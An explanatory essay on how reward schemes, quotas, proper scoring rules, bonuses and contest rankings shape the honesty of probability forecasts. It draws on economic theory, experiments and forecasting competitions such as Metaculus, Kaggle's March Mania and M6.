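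Guo and Shmaya found that Redfin, a property website, exaggerated how likely some houses were to sell quickly. Redfin calls a house a "hot home" if it says the house has at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. Of the 2,150 hot homes they followed in Cook County, Illinois, in March 2018, only 53.1% had an accepted offer in that time. Chance can't explain such a large gap if the homes sold independently. However, Redfin had labelled them all in the same fortnight, so a slow local market may explain part of it.

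### Quotas on what the expert may say

Listeners can also fix in advance how often an expert may make each report. They can do this without seeing any outcomes, but they have to know how often each report should occur. The best-known mechanism of this kind comes from *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005; published in *Econometrica* in 2007).

In their voting example, two people decide on many separate proposals. Each person is strongly for, weakly for, weakly against or strongly against each proposal, with equal probability. If there were only one proposal, anyone with a weak preference would claim a strong one. Under the quota, each person must make each of the four reports on a quarter of the proposals. Someone who claims a strong preference where theirs is weak must then claim a weak one where theirs is strong, and they lose more from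 the second misreport than they gain from the first.

Some false reports are unavoidable, since a person may feel strongly in favour of 28 proposals out of 100 when the quota is 25. The share of these forced lies shrinks in proportion to 1/√*K*, where *K* is the number of proposals. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022, *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*) loosened a bound in the original definition of approximate truthfulness, but the share of lies still goes to zero.

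The mechanism works because the decision rule is efficient, meaning that no other rule would make one person better off on average without making someone else worse off. If a person could gain by swapping their reports between proposals, building that swap into the rule would help them without hurting anyone else, so the original rule couldn't have been efficient.

An expert who wants to influence a listener may well gain from such swaps. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) gives the example of a used-car seller with 30% good cars and 70% bad ones, whose buyers want at least a 50% chance of a good car. The seller promises to pass all the good cars and enough bad ones to bring the pass rate to 60%. Each sale is worth 2 to the seller, and an unsold good car is worth 1. The seller averages 1.2 per car by keeping the promise, but can average 1.5 with the same pass rate by failing every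 good car and passing only bad ones. Buyers who see only the pass rate therefore can't trust the seller, and they learn nothing useful about the cars.

Lin and Liu contrast this with a school that grades its students for employers, with the same percentages. The school gains 2 when an employer hires a strong student and 1 when an employer hires a weak one. It gains 0.9 per student if it keeps its promise, but only 0.6 if it swaps strong students for weak ones. Under the quota, the school therefore keeps to its promised grading policy, though that policy still passes some weak students.

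In general, a quota enforces a reporting policy if the expert cannot raise their total payoff by reshuffling the reports among the cases. The voters in the *Econometrica* paper and the school in Lin and Liu's paper both meet this condition. *Calibrated Mechanism Design* (2025) uses a similar condition for decisions made over time. Its mechanism fills in simulated reports at the end of each block to make the frequencies match.

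An expert like the taxi firm, which earns the same from a booking whatever the weather, never gains from reshuffling, so a quota can hold it to any policy, including a slanted one. Jain (2026) shows in *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* that such an expert can get the full persuasion payoff in a repeated game with quotas, without ever seeing what the listener does. But Jain's equilibrium allows small gains from deviating. Under a stricter equilibrium concept, Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos found that repetition gives this kind of expert no advantage.

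The listener can prevent slant by combining a calibration test with a quota set to the truthful frequencies. In the weather example, the taxi firm would have to say 80% on half of the days and 20% on the other half. The quota would fix its bookings at half of the days, so it would gain nothing by lying. A firm that preferred bookings on dry days could still swap the two forecasts without breaking the quota, but it would fail the calibration test, because it can rain on 80% of the days given an 80% forecast only if those are exactly the days that follow rain. More generally, apart from the truthful forecasts themselves, no mean-preserving contraction of them has the same frequencies. The combination forces honesty in the long run, but only if the listener already knows how often an honest expert would state each probability.

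## When cumulative proper scores stay truthful and when they do not

The taxi firm slants its forecasts because it earns money from bookings. If a forecaster has no such side interest, an employer can pay it by a proper score on each question. Seeing its running total then gives the forecaster no reason to lie, but only if the reward, the questions and the outcomes meet certain conditions.

Points are easier to work with here than penalties. A forecast *p* earns 1 − (*p* − *y*)² points, or one minus the Brier penalty. A truthful 70% forecast earns 0.91 points if the event happens and 0.51 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.79.

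### Why the total so far doesn't matter

Suppose the forecaster receives a fixed amount *b* for every point. Before some question in the middle of the list, it has already earned *C* points. Its expected reward is then

*b* × (*C* + expected points on this question + expected points on later questions).

The forecaster can no longer change *C*. If the list of questions is fixed and the forecasts don't influence any outcomes, today's report can't change the points available later either. The forecaster may learn something about later events from today's outcome, but it would learn the same thing whatever it had reported. Today's report therefore affects only the points on this question, and under a proper score the truthful forecast maximizes the expected points, whatever *C* is.

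A forecaster may still change its forecasts after looking at its record. If only four of the last ten events it forecast at 70% happened, it may conclude that it is overconfident and truthfully say 60% the next time.

### A bonus for reaching a target

Now suppose the forecaster gets a single bonus if its total score reaches a target, and nothing otherwise. One question is left, and the forecaster believes the event has a 70% chance of happening.

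| Points still needed | Chance of the bonus if truthful | Best report | Chance of the bonus with that report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0% | 78% or more | 70% |
| 0.60 | 70% | 60% | 100% |
| 0.45 | 100% | 70% (truthful) | 100% |

In the top row, a 70% forecast earns only 0.91 points even if the event happens, which isn't enough. A 78% forecast would earn 0.952. In the middle row, the truthful forecast falls short if the event doesn't happen, while a 60% forecast earns enough either way, with 0.84 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

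A forecast of 50% always earns 0.75 points, so it guarantees the bonus for a forecaster who needs no more than that. One who needs more has to bet on one of the two outcomes. If they need between 0.75 and 0.91 points, the truthful forecast gives them as good a chance of the bonus as any other. The lies in the table reduce the expected score by only 0.006 and 0.01 points.

With more questions left, the forecaster can use *backward induction*. It first works out its best chance on the last question for every possible shortfall, and then chooses the earlier reports with those chances in mind. Suppose it needs 1.6 points from two independent questions, and believes that each event has a 70% chance. Truthful forecasts reach the target only if both events happen, which has a probability of 49%. The forecaster does better to say 62% first and then react:

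| First event | Points earned | Still needed | Second report | Chance of the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happens | 0.856 | 0.744 | 50% | 100% |
| Doesn't happen | 0.616 | 0.984 | 90% | 70% |

Its overall chance is 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 70% = 91%.

This plan requires seeing the first outcome. If the forecaster had to submit both forecasts together, its best chance of reaching 1.6 points would be 70%. For any pair of forecasts, the points from one combination of outcomes and from the opposite combination add up to at most 3, so they can't both reach 1.6. Withholding the first outcome therefore removes much of the gain from strategy, but 70% is still better than the 49% from honest forecasts.

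### When a point is worth more after one outcome

Many other rewards distort forecasts in a similar way, and one formula covers them. Let *V*₁ be the value to the forecaster of a little extra score if the event happens, and *V*₀ its value if the event doesn't happen. For rewards that change smoothly with the score, setting the derivative of the expected reward to zero gives

*p*/(1 − *p*) = *q*/(1 − *q*) × *V*₁/*V*₀.

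The forecaster therefore reports the odds it believes, multiplied by the ratio of a point's value in the two cases. When every point is worth the same, the ratio is 1 and the best report is truthful.

The formula also shows that in a long contest, a target hardly affects early reports and causes most of its distortion near the end. Suppose 100 questions remain, each with a 70% chance, and the forecaster plans to answer all the later ones truthfully. Its best report now is roughly 75% if it is one standard deviation behind the pace it needs, and roughly 66% if it is one standard deviation ahead. With 10,000 questions left, the figures are 70.5% and 69.5%.

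Even without a target, a risk-averse forecaster's best report under a proper score can depend on its running total. Such a forecaster values an extra point less when it already has many, so it gives up some points in the likelier case to have more in the other. If its satisfaction grows with the square root of its points, it reports about 65% on a first question where it believes 70%. After earning ten points, it reports 69.6%, because one more question now makes little difference to its total.

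A side bet also makes points worth more under one outcome than the other. Suppose the same forecaster thinks an event has a 50% chance and will receive one extra point from another task if it happens. Points are worth more to it if the event doesn't happen, so it reports about 41%. Economists call this *hedging*, or insuring against a loss.

Hoga and Lehmann (2026) point out in *Time preference effects in forecasting* that the timing of the payment matters too. In their example, Alice has won the first game of a best-of-three match. If each remaining game is even, she has a 75% chance of winning the series. She may win it in the second game, but she can't lose it before the third. Suppose the forecaster is paid as soon as the series ends, and values a payment after the second game 10% more than one after the third. Two thirds of Alice's series wins come after the second game, so *V*₁/*V*₀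 is 1 + 2/3 × 0.1 = 1.067, and the best report is 76.2%. If the question is whether Bob will win, the best report is too low by the same amount.

Hoga and Lehmann looked for this effect on Metaculus, an online platform where forecasters earn reputation points under a logarithmic score. They compared 775 questions that resolved on a fixed date with 798 that could resolve early only if the event happened. When the forecast was 25%, the event happened 23.2% of the time on the fixed-date questions and 17.1% on the others. They then compared each of 202 active forecasters' forecasts on the two kinds of question, weighting the forecasts to balance the topics. For events that happened 30% of the time, the average forecast was 32.9% on the fixed-date questions and 36.4% on the others.

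Impatience may not explain all of this. Hoga and Lehmann note that forecasts were too low on a small set of questions with the opposite wording, which a habit of giving high numbers wouldn't explain. But forecasters who honestly overestimate how often things change would produce the same pattern. The gap is also large for impatience alone to produce. Moving from 32.9% to 36.4% would require forecasters to value points from an early resolution about 17% more than points at the deadline, even though half of the forecasts covered less than 118 days.

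The simplest remedy, which Hoga and Lehmann prefer for most purposes, is to ask whether the event will happen by a set date and to withhold all rewards until then. They also considered making later rewards larger, but the organizer would have to know how impatient each forecaster is. A set date doesn't help with informal reputation, because a pundit who predicts a war gets credit as soon as it breaks out.

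### Choosing the questions

A forecaster that can choose its questions can improve its record without getting any better at forecasting, even if it answers every question truthfully. Suppose it has answered 100 hard questions with an average Brier score of 0.20 and an ECE of 0.06. It then adds 100 questions on which it is 99% sure, such as whether a stable government will survive the week. If it is right about those probabilities, its expected Brier score falls to 0.105 and its expected ECE to about 0.034.

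The forecaster can also use its running average to decide which questions to avoid. A truthful forecast of *q* has an expected penalty of *q*(1 − *q*), so a forecaster with an average of 0.20 expects a new question to improve that average only if its forecast is below 28% or above 72%. It would skip the more uncertain questions, where a client might most want advice.

A forecaster can also lower its expected average Brier score by choosing when to stop. On questions with a 70% chance, a truthful forecaster has an average score of 0.21. Suppose it stops after one question if the event happens, and otherwise answers exactly one more. Its final average is 0.09 with probability 0.7, 0.29 with probability 0.21 and 0.49 with probability 0.09, for an expected value of 0.168.

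The gain can be larger for the ECE. A forecaster who says 50% before each toss of a fair coin has an ECE of zero whenever there have been equal numbers of heads and tails. If the forecaster can stop at any time, it has a 92% chance of finishing with an ECE of zero within 100 tosses. If it must make at least 50 forecasts before stopping, the chance of doing so within 100 tosses is still about one half.

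Adding up scores instead of averaging them creates other problems. A forecaster gains by answering as many questions as possible if every answer earns points, and by answering none if every answer incurs a penalty. In *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, Lewis (2020) examined records on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and concluded that all the natural measures can be distorted or gamed.

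An organizer can prevent both tricks by fixing the questions in advance and requiring an answer to each. Where that isn't practical, the organizer can count only the difference between the forecaster's score and a reference forecast's score on the same question. If the reference forecast is also 99%, matching it earns nothing.

The proof also fails if a forecast changes the outcome. Suppose that publishing a forecast *p* of a bank's collapse makes the chance of collapse 0.2 + 0.6*p*. A forecast of 50% is then correct, but its Brier penalty is 0.25. A forecast of 100% raises the chance to 80% and has an expected penalty of 0.20, so the forecaster gains by making the event more predictable. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) considers audits whose expected penalty for the expert grows as the report moves away from the truth. A related problem arises when an expert has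 a stake in the decision based on the forecast. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) shows that a decision-maker who knows the expert's stake can design payments that remove the gain from misreporting.

### Random questions and lottery tickets

One of the two standard ways to deal with risk aversion is to pay for a single question, chosen at random after the last forecast. Points from different questions then never add up, so the running total doesn't affect the best report, as long as the forecaster considers each possible draw separately. But the forecaster still bears the risk within each question, so random payment can make its forecasts less truthful. The forecaster with square-root satisfaction now reports 65% every time, whereas under the ordinary scheme it would have reported 69.6% after earning ten points.

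The other way is to pay in chances of winning a prize. Hossain and Okui introduced this method in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*. The organizer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and pays a fixed prize if the forecaster's squared error is smaller than that number. A forecast that earns 0.91 points, with a squared error of 0.09, therefore has a 91% chance of winning. Because the forecaster either wins the prize or doesn't, its attitude to risk doesn't affect which forecast is best for it. It only has to prefer a higher chance of winning.

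The same idea works for a whole record. If the chance of winning the prize equals the average number of points per question, that chance is linear in the total, so the proof for a fixed payment per point applies again. In the two-question example with a target of 1.6 points, the strategic plan raised the chance of the bonus from 49% to 91%. With a lottery based on the average instead of a target, the truthful forecaster has a 79% chance and the strategic one 77%.

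However, the lottery keeps forecasts truthful only if the forecaster combines the chances correctly, trusts the draw, and has no other stake in the event. It also doesn't prevent the forecaster from choosing easy questions or stopping at a favorable time.

### What people do when they see the incentives

In theory, showing people a strictly proper reward should make them more honest, or at least no less so. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested this for the binarized rule with students in Pittsburgh in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*. The computer picked a red or a blue urn, and the students knew the probability of red (20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%). Their first task in each of ten rounds was to report that probability for a chance at $8, so any false report was easy to spot.

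When the chance of red is 80%, the reports compare as follows:

| Report | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% (truthful) | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The truthful report is best, but only slightly. A student who reports 70% instead of 80% loses one percentage point on average but gains 15 percentage points if the urn is blue.

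Danz and colleagues told every participant that accurate reports gave the best chance of winning, and varied only what other information they provided. Each version had about 60 participants.

| Information about the incentives | False reports, all probabilities | False reports, probabilities other than 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning shown for every report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
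| No numbers | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| Chances earned shown after each round: rounds 1–2 | 21.7% | 20.0% |
| Chances earned shown after each round: rounds 9–10 | 34.2% | 40.6% |

With the full information, false reports mostly moved towards 50%. Some students said afterwards that they liked having a 75% chance whichever urn it was. Risk aversion, measured in a separate task, didn't predict who misreported. The calculator reduced false reports, which suggests that some students had trouble combining the two chances, but they were still more common than in the group without numbers.

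The version with feedback is the closest to a visible running score. The students began as honestly as those who saw no numbers, but seeing what their reports had earned clearly made them misreport more. The misreporting was mostly not towards caution. In Danz and colleagues' figures for the last two rounds, 27.5% of the reports on probabilities other than 50% were too close to the nearer extreme, and only 8.7% had moved towards 50%. They nevertheless describe the change as a growing bias towards the centre, because false reports were more common for those probabilities than for 50%.

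*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the bias towards the centre using the original data, so it checks the analysis but adds no new evidence. Danz and colleagues also used new participants to repeat an older study of gender and competition. Men were more overconfident than women, as in the older study, when participants got no numbers about the incentives, but the difference disappeared from the stated beliefs when they got the numbers.

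These results don't show that the binarized rule is worse than the alternatives. Danz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which it did better than direct payment by the quadratic score. They also had students choose directly among the pairs of chances, without asking for a belief, and most still didn't pick the pair with the highest overall chance. The incentives themselves are therefore at least part of the problem. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes an online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in which methods with better theoretical properties did not always produce better data than asking people without rewarding accuracy.

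Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010), in *Belief elicitation in experiments*, tested whether people hedge between tasks. They compared an ordinary design, which pays people for both their decisions and their stated beliefs, with one that in theory leaves no room to hedge. Hedging was not a major problem unless the opportunity was very prominent. When it was easy to see and the incentive was strong, many participants hedged. Some others expected their opponents to hedge and changed their own play in response, so hedging can also bias the choices of people who don't hedge.

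The experiments suggest that people don't follow small incentives precisely. Students gave up a little expected reward under a proper rule, and many participants ignored a non-obvious chance to hedge. A program that optimizes its reward has no trouble combining probabilities, so these results are a poor guide to how it would behave under a target or a lottery.

### Hiring on a track record

The reward for a good record is often a job offer, which is a kind of target bonus. The incentive to misreport arises even before any offer, when the market is only forming an opinion of the expert. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, found that an expert who wants to appear well informed typically doesn't truthfully report everything it has observed. Deb, Pai and Said (2018), in *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters*, ask what an employer can do about this through its choice of hiring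 rule.

In their model, a politician watches a forecaster during an election campaign and decides afterwards whether to hire the forecaster. The forecaster receives one private signal per period about who will win. A good forecaster's signals are right more often than a weak one's, but both want the job. The politician sees only the reports and the election result.

Suppose there are three periods, and a good forecaster's signals are right 80% of the time and a weak one's 60%. If the employer could see the signals, it would hire only forecasters whose three signals were all right. That would be 51% of good forecasters and 22% of weak ones, a difference of about 30 percentage points. But a forecaster who knows the rule won't report a change of mind, because the employer never hires anyone with a mixed record. It reports its first signal three times. The employer then hires 80% of the good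 forecasters and 60% of the weak ones, so the difference shrinks to 20 points.

The employer does better to ask for one prediction after the third signal and hire if it is right. Forecasters then name the winner that most of their signals point to, and the difference is 25 points. Waiting longer helps at first, but eventually even weak forecasters have seen enough signals to get it right:

| Signals seen before the prediction | Good forecaster is right | Weak forecaster is right | Difference in percentage points |
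|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 20 |
| 3 | 90% | 65% | 25 |
| 5 | 94% | 68% | 26 |
| 9 | 98% | 73% | 25 |
| 21 | 99.9% | 83% | 17 |

Deb and colleagues prove that an employer who doesn't randomize does best by basing the hiring decision on a single, well-timed prediction. Any sequence of reports has one of four results: the employer always hires, never hires, hires if one candidate wins, or hires if the other does. If some sequence always led to a job, every forecaster would use it, and no forecaster would choose a sequence that never led to one. That leaves forecasters with a choice between the two candidates, which is a prediction. The result holds for very general kinds of information, and the employer doesn't have to commit to the rule in advance, but the event must have only two possible outcomes.

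Randomizing can improve the rule slightly. With three periods, the employer can let the forecaster choose whether to predict after the second signal or wait for the third. The job is guaranteed if an early prediction is right, but the probability of getting it is only 83% if a later one is right. Forecasters whose first two signals agree predict early, and good forecasters' first two signals agree more often. The difference rises from 24.8 to 25.3 points.

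The rule gives forecasters no incentive to lie, but it yields little information. Even if the employer asks for a percentage, the hiring decision depends only on which side of 50% it falls, so a forecaster has no reason to distinguish 55% from 95%. The rule also judges the forecaster on a single event, where luck plays a large part. Even in the best row of the table, a weak forecaster gets the job 68% of the time.

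Deb and colleagues assume that signals arrive without effort. Li and Libgober (2023), in *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn*, study a forecaster who must work for them and can secretly stop, such as an analyst searching a company's accounts for warning signs. The reward is again a chance of something with a fixed value, such as a recommendation. If this chance grew over time for forecasters who had found nothing, they could stop working and wait before reporting. A single final report, scored by a rule that doesn't change over time, gives the strongest incentive to keep searching if any discovery settles the question, or if discoveries can point in only one direction. When discoveries are inconclusive and can point either way, the employer may need to let forecasters report along the way and make the reward depend on when they report.

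## Rankings, prizes and public leaderboards

Unlike a bonus target that an employer sets in advance, the score needed to win a contest depends on the other forecasters, and nobody knows it until the last event resolves. In a *winner-take-all contest*, only the forecaster with the best total score gains anything, so the margin of victory doesn't affect the reward.

That makes luck valuable to some contestants and dangerous to others. Suppose two forecasters compete, and the final lead of one over the other follows a bell curve. False forecasts lower the average lead, but they can also widen or narrow the spread:

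| Position and strategy | Average final lead, in points | Standard deviation | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind, truthful | −1.0 | 1.0 | 16% |
| Behind, taking more risk | −1.1 | 1.5 | 23% |
| Ahead, truthful | +1.0 | 1.0 | 84% |
| Ahead, taking less risk | +0.9 | 0.7 | 90% |

Under the Brier score, an event can change one forecaster's lead over another only if their forecasts differ. If they report probabilities *p* and *r*, the lead after the event is 2 × |*p* − *r*| points higher with one outcome than with the other. A contestant who needs luck to win should therefore disagree with the rival more than its beliefs justify, and one who wants to avoid risk should disagree less. When the rival's forecast is close to 50%, disagreeing more means *extremizing*, or reporting a probability farther from 50% than one believes, and disagreeing less means *moderating*, or reporting one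 nearer to 50%.

### Contests over one or two events

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who care about their score under a proper scoring rule and about doing better than someone else. In their model, such a forecaster should typically report probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than they believe.

For example, suppose an event has a 70% chance, and the rival's forecast is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. A forecast of *p* beats the rival if the event happens and the rival said less than *p*, or if it doesn't happen and the rival said more. The chance of this is 0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.3 + 0.4*p*, which is highest when *p* is 100%. A forecaster who values winning as much as half a point of score does best by saying 80%, because beyond that the further loss in score outweighs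 the added chance of winning.

Lichtendahl and Winkler also show how a decision-maker can revise the probabilities that competitive forecasters report. This works for the forecaster who says 80%, but not for one who cares only about winning and says 100% whether the true belief is 55% or 95%.

In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) analyze a contest between two forecasters who care only about winning, one better informed than the other. The informed forecaster knows that the event has, for example, a 70% chance. The other knows only that the chance is either 70% or 30%, so its honest forecast is 50%. In equilibrium, neither reports its true belief. The informed forecaster says 100%, and the other picks 0% or 100% at random. The informed forecaster then wins 60% of the time. Saying 70% would win only half the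 time, because it would beat the rival only when the rival guessed wrong.

More rivals make honesty even less attractive. If ten rivals each pick 0% or 100% at random, a forecast in between wins only when all ten pick the wrong side, which happens about once in a thousand contests.

Even with only two events, the informed forecaster misreports its probabilities in equilibrium. If each event has a favoured outcome with a 60% chance, it reports 50% on both events 37.5% of the time. Otherwise it reports 100% for one favourite and 50% on the other event. This strategy wins 56% of the time, while truthful forecasts would win 44% against the same rival.

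### Do long contests restore honesty?

Many organizers accept these problems because they expect them to fade as the number of events grows. Monroe and colleagues call this view "folklore" and quote the line "in the long run it is best to be 'honest'" from Aldous's *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) as an example. The example is a little unfair, because the line is about expected scores, and Aldous notes later in the paper that a player who only wants to win shouldn't be truthful.

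To test the folklore, Monroe and colleagues extend the one-event contest to any number of independent events. One forecaster knows which outcome is the favourite each time, and the others still believe 50%. With 100 events and favourites at 60%, the truthful forecaster beats a rival who says 50% throughout if more than 55 favourites win. If it says 55% instead, it needs only 53. Its expected Brier score gets worse, from 0.24 to 0.2425, but its chance of winning goes up:

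| Number of events | Chance of winning when saying 60% (truthful) | Chance of winning when saying 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67.5% | 75.5% |
| 100 | 84.5% | 93.6% |
| 400 | 97.9% | 99.9% |

Reporting 51% would raise the chance of beating the rival further, to 97% over 100 events, as long as the rival stays at exactly 50%. The theorem uses the midpoint between the forecaster's belief and 50% so that it also covers rivals who are only roughly truthful.

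The proof is geometric. Under the Brier score, the forecaster whose list of forecasts is closest to the list of outcomes wins. Whatever the outcomes, the moderated list is either closer to them than every rival's list or closer than the truthful list. Moderating therefore never turns a win into a loss, and for some outcomes it turns a loss into a win. So no equilibrium is even approximately truthful, however many events there are.

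The paper illustrates the theorem with 32 events at 90%, but the theorem's conditions require about 2,300 events at that probability. In a contest that long, the truthful forecaster loses only if fewer than 70% of the favourites win when 90% should. The chance of that is below 1 in 10<sup>150</sup>, so moderating its forecasts gains it essentially nothing. The theorem still refutes the folklore as a claim about best strategies, but the slightest concern for accuracy would make a leader that far ahead truthful again. The incentive to moderate is real in contests of intermediate length, which are long enough to give the better forecaster an edge and short enough for luck to overturn it.

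There is also a positive result, for two forecasters who are evenly matched. If neither knows who will win, a single event changes the chance of winning almost in proportion to the points earned on it. The contest then resembles a fixed payment per point, under which the truthful forecast is best. Monroe and colleagues prove that both will be approximately truthful under roughly these conditions:

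- Neither can predict the other's forecasts exactly, so the difference in their scores on each event is uncertain and varies smoothly.
- The standard deviation of the final difference is at least 4 points.
- Each believes that its chance of winning is between about 20% and 80%, even with its best strategy.

The largest lie on any event then shrinks in proportion to *m*<sup>−1/4</sup>, where *m* is the number of events, so halving it takes 16 times as many events. The constants in the proof are so loose that the bound doesn't rule out any report until the contest has about 27 million events.

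The last two conditions are also in tension. Suppose the events are close to even and each forecaster's guess at the other's forecast is typically off by 20 percentage points. It then takes about 400 events to reach a standard deviation of 4 points. By then, a forecaster whose average squared error is 0.01 worse than the rival's is 4 points behind and has a 16% chance of winning, which is outside the range. Monroe and colleagues therefore expect the result to apply to contests of moderate length, such as geopolitical tournaments.

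In a contest with more than two good forecasters, even evenly matched ones are each likely to trail the best of the others. If 100 equally skilled contestants have independent scores, the best score is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so each contestant needs unusual luck to win. Monroe and colleagues conjecture that this is why skilled forecasters extremize in real contests. They also conjecture that it is rare for a single forecaster to be far ahead of everyone else and so want to moderate. They are less sure about weak forecasters. In the version of their paper published in 2025, they add that in numerical experiments they haven't found an extremizing strategy that works for the weaker side in very long contests.

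### How seldom the best forecaster wins

Luck can decide a contest even if nobody is gaming it. Aldous simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 questions, with true probabilities from 5% to 95%. Each contestant missed the true probability by a fixed amount, from zero for the best contestant to 30 percentage points for the worst, upwards or downwards at random on each question.

In one-on-one comparisons, the better forecaster usually won. A forecaster with an error of 10 points beat one with an error of 15 points 78% of the time. But the winner of the whole tournament was most often around the 100th best of the 300, and the best forecaster never won.

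Less accurate forecasters can beat better ones by chance. If every event has a 50% chance, a perfect forecaster says 50% each time and always gets a total penalty of 25. A contestant who says 40% or 60% at random has an expected penalty of 26, with a standard deviation of 1, and beats the perfect forecaster about 14% of the time. With ten such contestants, there is a 77% chance that at least one beats the perfect forecaster. In the simulation, the best forecasters make nearly the same predictions and get nearly the same score. The less accurate ones vary more, and a few make errors that happen to improve their scores. Their random errors create the variance that a strategic contestant would create on purpose.

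The result depends on some forecasters being almost perfect. When Aldous raised everyone's error by 5, 10 or 15 points, the better forecasters again became more likely to win, though winners still came from farther down the ranking than one might expect. The simulation also assumes that contestants make independent mistakes. Real contestants read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, as Aldous acknowledges, so their forecasts cover fewer of the combinations that could win by luck.

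For an organizer, choosing a good forecaster and collecting honest forecasts are separate goals. Monroe and colleagues conjecture that a contest can identify a good forecaster even when it fails to collect honest forecasts, if there are enough events relative to the differences in skill. Aldous's simulations suggest that 100 questions aren't enough when 300 people enter.

### Entries fixed in advance

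Contestants can play for rank without seeing a running score. In March Machine Learning Mania, Kaggle's annual contest on the American college basketball tournament, everyone submits a win probability for every possible pairing before the first game. The score is the average logarithmic penalty over the games played, 63 in the men's tournament. The winners of the first contest, in 2014, estimated by simulation that even an entry with the exact probability of every game would have had at most a 50% chance of finishing in the top ten of 433.

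Arfa (2015), who came 79th of 341 teams the following year, listed "gamble more" among the lessons, meaning that contestants should adjust their predictions for a few games by hand. Most of the top teams and most of the bottom teams had done this, because such changes could move an entry a long way up or down the ranking. Arfa's team had a penalty of 0.480 and the winner 0.439. A contestant with Arfa's score who had predicted 50% for four games could have changed each prediction to 99%. If all four picks were right, which has a 1 in 16 chance, the penalty would have fallen to 0.437, enough to win. Each wrong pick would have added 0.062, and a single one would have left the entry worse than the median of 0.489.

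Andrew Landgraf, a statistician, won the 2017 contest with a submission chosen to maximize his chance of a prize. He told Kaggle in an interview that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' submissions, which he estimated from an earlier year's entries. He then simulated the tournament and the leaderboard 10,000 times and looked for the submission that most often finished in the top five, where it would earn a prize. He estimated that this submission had a 25% chance of a prize, compared with 15% if he had submitted his honest probabilities.

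Those figures come from a contestant's own model of his rivals, and one win isn't enough to confirm them. Landgraf compared the model with the real leaderboards. It matched 2016 well, but in 2017 more entries had low penalties than it predicted, although the fifth-place score was about right. Some of the gain may also come from diversification, because the optimized submission consisted of two entries and the 15% seems to refer to one.

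Landgraf beat more than 440 competitors and said the goal was to "maximize that luck", according to *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*, an article by his employer, Battelle. For the next year's contest, which paid only the top three, he put his chance of a prize at about 4%. The field has since grown a lot, reaching 3,485 entries in 2026 (LaRock, 2026, *Fail Better, Then Finish 21st*). A larger field raises the score needed to win, which makes gambling more worthwhile.

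Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated small tournaments to test how much a contestant who knew the true probability distributions could gain by misreporting them. This contestant faced 30 others of varying skill on five questions about quantities, such as a price, and each forecast was a whole probability distribution. With truthful forecasts, the contestant finished in the top three 13.5% of the time, not much more than the 9.7% expected by chance. Distorting the forecast on one question raised the figure to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. Chance probably inflates these gains a little, because Sempere and Lawsen searched many distortions and reported the best. With more than about ten questions, distorting a single one helped much less.

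In a simulated contest with ten yes/no questions, the contestants who did best were skilled forecasters who changed their forecast nearest to 50% to either 0% or 100% at random. Equally skilled forecasters who reported their true probabilities reached the top five less often than any other group, including the unskilled forecasters.

### Contests with feedback between rounds

Forecasters who can see a leaderboard during the contest can tell whether to seek risk or avoid it. Suppose one question is left, both contestants believe the event has a 70% chance, and the leader is 0.1 points ahead. If both say 70%, the leader is certain to win. If the follower says 60% instead and the event doesn't happen, the follower's penalty is 0.36 and the leader's is 0.49, so the follower wins. Misreporting therefore gives the follower a 30% chance of winning and raises their expected penalty by 0.01. Moving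 towards 50% works here, but moving to 100% wouldn't, because it would gain at most 0.09 points on the leader, which is less than the lead.

Economists have studied the same pattern in other races. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models two contestants who watch each other's progress and choose at every moment between a safe action and a risky one. Staying in the race takes continued effort. The follower always takes the risky action, however low its average return, until the gap is so large that it gives up. The leader takes the safe action when the risky one has a lower average return. If the risky action's average return is somewhat higher, the leader also takes risks when the follower is about to give up, to try to drive it out.

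A false forecast is like the risky action with a poor return, because it always lowers the expected score. The model therefore predicts that a visible leaderboard will distort the followers' forecasts before the leader's, and that those far behind will stop trying. It doesn't account for the leader's ability in forecasting contests to copy a follower's forecasts, which makes the follower less likely to catch up by luck.

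The best-documented case of someone adjusting risk according to their rank comes from the M6 Financial Forecasting Competition, which ran from March 2022 to February 2023. Every four weeks, participants predicted how 100 stocks and funds would rank by return and separately submitted an investment portfolio. *Designing Time-Series Models With Hypernetworks & Adversarial Portfolios* (Staněk, 2024) describes the entry that came fourth in forecasting, sixth in investment and first overall.

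Staněk adjusted risk only in the investment part. His probability forecasts came from a statistical model, and he had failed to turn them into portfolios with reliably good returns, so he chose portfolios based on his leaderboard position. When a good final rank looked unlikely, he made his results less correlated with other participants' results, and once he had a good rank, he made them more correlated. His simulations indicate that this strategy can considerably raise the chance of a top place, even though its expected returns are negative.

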